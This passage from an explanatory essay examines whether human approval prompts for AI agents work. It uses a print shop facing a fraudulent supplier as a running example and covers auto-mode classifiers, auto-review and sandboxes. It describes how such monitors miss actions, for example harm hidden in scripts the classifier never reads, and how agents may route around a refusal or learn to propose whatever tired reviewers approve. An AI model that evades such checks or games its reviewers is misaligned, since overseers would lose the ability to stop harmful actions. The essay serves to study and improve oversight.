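The court's presiding judge at the time explained in letters to the Senate that this figure counts only final applications (Walton, 2013). The government normally has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the law, phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of the draft's weaknesses for the judge. The government then learns whether the judge is inclined to approve the request, attach conditions or ask for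 more information. It can amend the application, ask for a hearing or drop the request. Between July and September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

The Department of Justice (2026) reported both ways of counting for 2025. The court approved all 250 final applications that sought electronic surveillance and modified its orders in eight of them, or about 3%. The federal courts' statistics start from the 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches. The court granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. By this count, it changed or denied 39% of proposals.

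Changes to applications don't prove that the court protects anyone. Walton acknowledged that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court caused it, can be a judgment call. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the numbers were "practically useless" unless people knew what kind of resistance the court offered, and he doubted that the resistance was very forceful. A court could slightly shorten the surveillance in 39% of applications and still approve every unjustified wiretap.

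The judges also depend on what the government tells them. *Justice Department IG Releases Audit of FISA Procedures* (Klehm and Kurup, 2021) describes an audit of 29 applications that found more than 400 failures to follow the FBI's rules for documenting its factual claims. A missing document doesn't make a claim false, but an earlier investigation found worse problems in a wiretap application that the court had approved. According to the radio station WRVO, the FBI's application to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, had 17 significant errors or omissions. The print shop's owner is in a similar position if all her information about Norfield comes from the agent's summary.

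### Would an agent adapt to its reviewer?

The court can influence the government's lawyers because they appear before it repeatedly. The court keeps the judge's notes and the staff lawyer's analysis of every application, so a request for renewal faces the same objections as before. The lawyers also learn why a judge was dissatisfied.

When a user refuses an action, the agent can see the refusal and adapt within the session. It may propose something safer, but it may also look for another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the owner refuses to pay Norfield's $2,000 deposit, the agent might offer to pay $1,000 now and $1,000 next week. That would be a sensible compromise if she objected to the size of the payment, but not if she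 thought Norfield was a fraud.

The owner's approval rate can rise because her earlier refusals improved the agent's proposals, much as the court's questions improve applications. Suppose she refuses a new supplier's offer and writes, "Get two references first." If the agent stores this rule, the next new supplier's offer will reach her with references or not at all. The agent may keep nothing between sessions, however, unless software saves her answers and reasons. The company that runs the agent could measure the effect of her answers by recording the agent's first draft of each proposal and counting how many drafts it changed or dropped because of them.

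Agents could also adapt through training, with less predictable results. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they will train models to propose whatever reviewers approve. Careful reviewers would reward well-supported requests, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired ones would reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make reviewers even less careful. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't measure it. It can arise without any intent on the agent's part if what reviewers approve differs from what is safe.

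The surveillance court is a poor precedent for a reviewer who doesn't read the prompts. The government's lawyers revise their applications because someone has spent days looking for weaknesses. When an agent's owner approves everything in two seconds, the agent can learn only that any proposal will be approved.

### The case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that the policies make faulty systems appear safe, while vendors and government agencies shift the blame for mistakes to the low-level staff who operate them.

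Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check when the decision is due, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The print shop's owner, by contrast, can at least phone Norfield's other customers. Green also mentions an exception, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence therefore shows that human oversight is unreliable but sometimes works.

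Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, not simply remove the human. The justification would have to be in writing, include evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and be open to public review before the agency could go ahead. A company selling purchasing agents could meet a similar standard by publishing its reviewers' detection rate before telling customers that a human checks every risky payment.

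In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human with little real control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An approval prompt can easily put a reviewer in this position, because it records who gave the approval.

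Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. If the print shop's agent compares suppliers for three years, the owner may no longer know what paper should cost and so fail to suspect a fraudulent offer at half price.

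One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem, but they answer that reviewers rarely read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. They therefore propose software changes and also workplace changes, such as breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and regular practice without AI.

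The paper argues from other people's research and reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence that people lose skills comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own accounts, and nobody has followed the same reviewers of agents for years. The short-term decline in attention is much better established than a lasting loss of ability.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on the output too much.

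These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The standalone category covers uses such as choosing job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that buys paper for a print shop would not normally fall under it, but one that screened the shop's job applicants would.

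Article 14 mentions automation bias but sets no minimum detection rate. A developer could warn reviewers about the bias and give them a stop button, and they could still miss most of the dangerous actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, recommends judging oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene and how much effort it takes, rather than by whether an approval step exists.

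An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, deals more directly with reviewers who approve everything. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Green warns that this gives organisations a reason to add a token human to avoid the restriction. To prevent this, the UK's data protection authority advises that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has merely "rubberstamped" it. But neither this guidance nor the other policies Green examined set a standard for telling a rubber stamp from a real review, and an approval rate can't provide one.

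### What survives when nobody reads the prompt

Requiring approval can stop harmful actions, deter people from attempting them, record who allowed what, and assign responsibility. Some of these functions depend more than others on the reviewer's attention.

Whether an approval prompt stops dangerous actions depends almost entirely on how often the reviewer refuses them. A reviewer who refuses 5% of dangerous actions lets 19 out of 20 through. The prompt may still stop a few by accident, for instance if a fraudulent offer expires while the owner is on holiday, but a fixed delay would do the same without asking her anything.

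Deterrence fails too, at least against strangers. Suppose a fake offer costs a fraudster $20 to prepare and brings in $2,000 if it succeeds. The fraudster makes an average profit of $1,708 per offer against a reviewer who refuses 13.6% of frauds, and $380 against one who refuses 80%. Fraud stops being profitable only when the reviewer refuses 99%. Deterrence works better when a refusal has further consequences, such as a report that gets the fraudster banned from a marketplace, or when the other party has something to lose. A regular supplier that believes the owner reads its invoices may not risk padding one, and this belief can last for a while after she stops reading them.

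A reviewer who approves nearly everything still leaves a record. If Norfield turns out to be a fraud, the log of approvals will show when the shop paid, how much, and who allowed it, which helps the owner dispute the payment and find others like it. But software can keep that log without interrupting anyone. The approval adds only evidence that a particular person had a chance to object, and an auditor could easily mistake it for proof that the person checked. The log would be more useful if it also included what the prompt displayed and how long the reviewer had it open.

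A reviewer who approves nearly everything is still formally responsible for those approvals, but whether that is fair depends on the reviewer's situation. The print shop's owner chose her agent, sets its limits and would have kept the savings from a good deal, so she can reasonably bear a loss that she approved. A reviewer might instead be an employee who answers prompts for dozens of shops, with 35 seconds for each prompt and only the agent's summary to go on. If that employee approves Norfield's deposit, most of the responsibility lies with the company that decided how many prompts one person should answer.

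## What works better than asking a human about every action?

Software can answer most approval prompts before they reach a person. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, after the test in which a classifier stopped 89% of dangerous commands and paid testers stopped 13.6%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in the year, explains what happens to each action in this *auto mode*:

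1. Some actions go ahead without a check. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the user's project, where the user can usually restore earlier versions. Specific permissions that the user has granted still apply, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to let the agent run whatever it likes.
2. For every other action, the classifier gives a one-word answer without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
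3. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the decision returns to the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't read the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has seen, so neither the agent nor a stranger can use them to get an action approved. A separate filter scans incoming content for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

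Auto mode is for programming, but a purchasing agent could use the same design. The classifier would receive the print shop owner's instruction to find cheaper paper and the proposed $600 payment to Norfield, but not Norfield's message. A persuasive story in that message about an urgent deposit would therefore have no effect on the classifier, but it would also miss any signs of fraud there.

By default, auto mode trusts only the folder and the code repository that the user is working in. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, any destination the user hasn't listed counts as external, so sending data there may be a leak. A general request such as "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but a request that names this action does. By the same logic, "find cheaper paper" would not authorise a deposit to an unlisted supplier, but "pay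 Norfield's $600 deposit" would. In the second case, the classifier gives no protection against fraud, because the owner has asked for the payment that the fraudster wants.

### How often does auto mode make mistakes?

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions stopped | Overreaching actions missed |
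|---|---|---|
| Fast first answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them overreach. The classifier's first stage alone would stop about nine of the ten, along with 849 harmless actions. With the second stage, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten and 40 harmless actions. A company could ask a person to review the roughly 810 actions on which the stages disagree. At $5 a prompt, this would cost about $4,000 and stop one more overreaching action if the reviewer caught it.

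With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for instance because the user had approved something similar. A purchasing agent's classifier might likewise take the owner's consent to a $50 order from Norfield as consent to a $600 deposit.

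*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports many more misses on 128 harder requests, which deliberately left the scope or risk of the task unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because more than a third of all the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their requests differ from ordinary use, so these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

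In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so their result reflects the design more than Anthropic's product. Across 682 programming tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. Much of the remaining harm was hidden in scripts, which the classifier couldn't detect because it read only the command. Similarly, an agent can't tell from the wording of Norfield's request whether any paper exists.

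In Anthropic's August comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are hard to interpret because users chose which mode to use, Anthropic has an interest in the result, and it doesn't report how often each kind of session was flagged. If its systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, reversing the order of the percentages.

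Hostile messages are the most relevant threat for an agent that deals with strangers. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode through planted instructions, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same generation of models without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much protection the classifier adds. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

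### What other developers do

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. When an action would go beyond those limits, a second agent can decide in the user's place whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so a person answered three questions instead of 720.

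The reviewing agent refused 90.3% of overreaching actions in artificial test cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it, and that it never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it changes the reviewer but not the sandbox's limits.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that fixed rules decide how risky a request is. A language model's assessment can be an extra input, but the model shouldn't decide if it has read the same untrusted content as the agent. At the print shop, a rule that holds every payment to a new bank account would apply no matter how convincing Norfield's messages were.

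### Can one model catch another's mistakes?

An automated reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Leading models from three companies were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

Suppose an agent and its reviewer each misjudge 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases, and the reviewer would correct 92% of the agent's errors. If both were wrong 7.7 times as often as that, or in about 4.9% of cases, the reviewer would correct only about 38% of the agent's errors.

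Adding reviewers helps less than you would expect from their number. Five smaller models, each given two styles of instruction, produced ten judgments that held about as much information as those of 3.5 independent judges. Adding smaller models to a panel of three leading models increased the independent information, but the three leading models alone reached the right majority decision slightly more often (93.3% against 91.5%).

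Choosing a reviewer from a different company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. In the newer study, however, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. The evidence on favouritism is also mixed. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), one Claude model was too lenient towards a Claude agent's failures, and one GPT model was too lenient towards a GPT agent's. But a second GPT model was harsher on the GPT agent.

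None of these studies involved fraud. But if Norfield's offer reads exactly like an honest one, every model that reads it will probably rate it as plausible. The shop would learn more from checking who owns the bank account than from having another model read the offer.

### Approving plans and rules in advance

Claude Code's users refuse 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single prompts, probably for several reasons. A plan arrives before the work begins, while the user is still thinking about what they want, whereas prompts interrupt them later. A plan also describes the whole task in ordinary language, and refusing it wastes little work because the agent just writes another. Plans may also deserve refusal more often, because most single commands are routine.

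Users may refuse a plan because it is too slow or too elaborate, so the 39% doesn't show that people notice dangerous plans. To test whether they do, someone would have to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count the refusals, as Anthropic did with single commands.

The print shop's owner could approve a plan to get quotes from three suppliers and order 40 boxes from the cheapest, for up to $800. She might notice that the plan includes no check on new suppliers. But nobody can foresee what Norfield will say. It may want a deposit, a two-year contract or the names of the shop's customers. If the owner has approved "whatever is needed to complete the order", Norfield can in effect decide the rest of the plan. The plan should instead list what ends the approval, such as any request for payment before delivery.

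These conditions work like standing rules, which performed badly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Three groups in the study supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants in one group answered a prompt for every action. In the second group, a model had already approved eight harmless actions. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

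| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Time spent, including setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People with rules set 114 of the 140 to "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 16 rules said "never". The researcher recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully random.

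Fewer prompts didn't make participants more careful, though sessions of about two minutes are too short to test fatigue. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people approved nearly half of them. Refusing every flagged action would have blocked all seven, along with three of the 11 actions the task required. So the print shop's owner would be safer forbidding her agent to pay deposits to new suppliers than having it ask her first, provided she can do without the deals this rules out.

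### Limits that need no attention

Some safeguards work even if nobody reads anything. In the earlier example of a $600 deposit to an unknown supplier with a 2% chance of fraud, the shop loses an average of $12 if the agent pays without asking. The numbers in the table are invented, except for the 13.6% detection rate.

| Safeguard | Average fraud loss that remains | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
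| Ask an owner who catches 13.6% of frauds | $10.37 | $5 of her time |
| Ask an owner who catches 80% of frauds | $2.40 | $5 of her time |
| Cap the deposit at $300 | $6.00 | Norfield may decline |
| Wait a day, in which a fifth of frauds come to light | $9.60 | The offer may expire |
| Pay by a method that recovers 90% after a fraud | $1.20 | The effort of a dispute |
| Use escrow that saves 95% of the money | $0.60 | An $18 fee |

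The spending cap protects the shop as much as an owner who catches half of all frauds would, and it works as well on the thousandth offer as on the first. It should apply to new suppliers as a group as well as to each one. Otherwise, a fraudster with 20 company names could collect $300 under each, or $6,000 in all.

In *escrow*, a third party holds the money until the paper arrives. It leaves the smallest fraud loss in the table, but its $18 fee is more than the average loss it prevents. The fee is worth paying only if the chance of fraud is above about 3%. Offering escrow can also reveal something about the supplier, since a fraudster gains little from a sale if the money isn't released. But the shop must choose the service itself, because a fraudster could suggest a fake one. And if Norfield sends bad paper, someone still has to judge the dispute.

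A *delay* helps only if someone could spot a problem in the meantime. Another shop might report Norfield, or the owner might review the day's unusual payments that evening with her accounts open. The software also needs a rule for when she doesn't respond. Letting the payment go ahead means the delay protects her only when she checks in time, while blocking it means that honest offers lapse. AWS recommends typically blocking the action when time runs out.

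*Undo* works poorly once something has left the user's control. Wu and colleagues tested a file system that showed an agent its changes after each command and let it reverse them. Harm still occurred in 21.2% of the 682 tasks, slightly more than with no approval, because nobody can take back a password that the agent has already sent. The design also depends on the agent noticing its own mistake. In a second set of 102 tasks, the user wanted to run a tool that secretly damaged a file. The agent reversed nothing in 36 of them, and 33 of those ended in harm.

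An *isolated environment* lets software try an action before anything becomes permanent. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the user's workspace, records its effects, and gives a model a short report on them. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with sabotaged tools, compared with 62.7% under the auto-mode design, and Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. The trial run added about half a second to each command that Caper allowed, and the model's check typically took about three more seconds. Wu and colleagues tested their own system, and no one in their tests tried to deceive it.

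The shop can isolate Norfield's attachments by opening them with an agent that has no access to the bank account. A trial run of the payment wouldn't help, because it would show the amount and the payee, which the owner already knows, but not whether Norfield will deliver.

*Narrow permissions that expire* limit what a hijacked or mistaken agent can do. The shop could give its agent a card number that works only for Norfield, up to $50, until Friday. AWS advises tying each standing permission to a specific action or resource, making it easy to revoke, and excluding risky actions or asking for fresh approval at intervals. It advises against permissions that cover every future action of a given type. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, for instance when the card expires before Norfield confirms the order.

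### Asking only when software detects a risk

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that asks for approval only when something looks risky. In the experiment, 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants first listed facts about themselves that they didn't want the others to know. The table covers the 150 people whose agent had access to those facts and revealed at least one in the messages it wrote.

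| When the agent asked before sending | Noticed private information | Removed some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 31 of 50 (62%) | 30 |
| Only when software detected sensitive information | 34 of 50 (68%) | 28 |
| Never | 29 of 50 (58%) | Not possible |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking selectively helps people notice leaks. The difference from always asking is three people out of 50, which could easily be chance. Slightly fewer people in the selective group removed anything. The result is better evidence that selective asking does no great harm to oversight than that it helps. Each agent sent only five messages, so the people who approved every message had little time to grow tired of it.

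The detector also missed 61 leaks, about 16% of them, though it raised only three false alarms across all 2,250 messages. The researchers replaced participants for whom it had missed leaks and never given a correct warning. In real use, those people would have had no chance to stop the leaks.

Participants whose agent asked selectively trusted it more and felt more in control than those whose agent always asked. Those feelings could make people more willing to keep the safeguard on, but they are a poor measure of safety, since the participants weren't clearly better protected. The trigger for asking also depended on a message's content, not on who would read it. A purchasing agent would have to judge Norfield as well, which is harder than recognising a fact its owner has marked as private.

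### Improving the reviews that remain

An approval prompt can give the reviewer more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 people approve or refuse requests, half of them harmful, in email, document and purchasing tasks. In one example, the agent wants to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from invoice details the user had said not to share. Each group of 20 saw one kind of prompt.

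| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

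Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Linking those facts to a consequence saved time, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it affected harmful approvals.

Even a small drop in harmless approvals can outweigh the extra fraud caught. In the earlier envelope deal, with a $2,000 deposit, a $400 saving and a 2% chance of fraud, the best prompt would prevent $12.33 more fraud per deal on average than the short description, but lose $22.87 more in good deals. The difference in harmless approvals was only seven requests out of 120 and could be due to chance, and reviewers who rarely see fraud would probably refuse fewer harmless requests. Still, a shop that measured only the frauds its owner caught could adopt a prompt that costs it money. The shop would lose fewer good deals if the owner could also answer "get references first".

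For an unverified counterparty, the prompt should separate what software has checked from what the counterparty claims. The one about Norfield might read:

- **Checked:** the company registered three weeks ago; the bank account is in its name; this shop has never bought from it.
- **Norfield's claims:** it has 200 customers; the discount ends tonight.
- **Not confirmed:** whether its agent may offer this discount.
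- **If this is a fraud:** the shop loses $600 and probably can't recover it.

The last line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. The experiment with 80 people didn't test prompts containing facts about a counterparty, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

*Planted tests* measure whether reviewers notice problems. Airport scanners do this by projecting stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of real bags. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many of the images. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less useful because screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons.

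The company with the narrow trigger, which raises 278 prompts a month, could add 14 fake fraud attempts a month that do nothing if a reviewer approves them. At $5 each, they would cost $70. After six months, the company would know its reviewers' overall detection rate to within about ten percentage points. The owner of a single print shop sees too few prompts for this, but the company that sells her the agent could pool results from many shops.

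A *second reviewer* helps most when both reviewers are already fairly good. If each independently catches 60% of frauds, together they catch 84%, but at 13.6% each they catch only about 25%. If either can refuse, wrong refusals also rise, from 5% each to nearly 10% together. Two people who read the same summary are unlikely to be independent, and each may rely on the other to be careful. It would be better for one to read the prompt while the other phones the supplier.

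Requiring a reason for each approval may make reviewers think. Hospital warnings that required one perhaps had this effect, but doctors also learned to pick a meaningless reason. It is more useful to ask a question whose answer isn't in the prompt, as number matching does for logins. For example, the owner might have to enter the name of the Norfield customer she spoke to.

### What is left for people

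The owner has to decide how much she can afford to lose on a stranger, which suppliers belong on the trusted list, and which data must never leave the shop. If she sets the loss limit at $300, software can enforce it. She has only a few such decisions to make, and she can make them when no offer is about to expire.

Someone must also check what the automated reviewer allows. Its wrong refusals are easy to find because the agent gets stuck and the owner complains, whereas a fraud it allows may look like any other payment. The company could compare deposits with deliveries each month and have a person investigate any deposit for which no paper arrived. It would find some frauds too late to recover the money, but could still change the rules before the next one.

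The owner may also know something about Norfield that her agent doesn't, but the agent makes no use of this if it asks her only whether to pay $600. It could ask whether she knows anyone who has dealt with the company.
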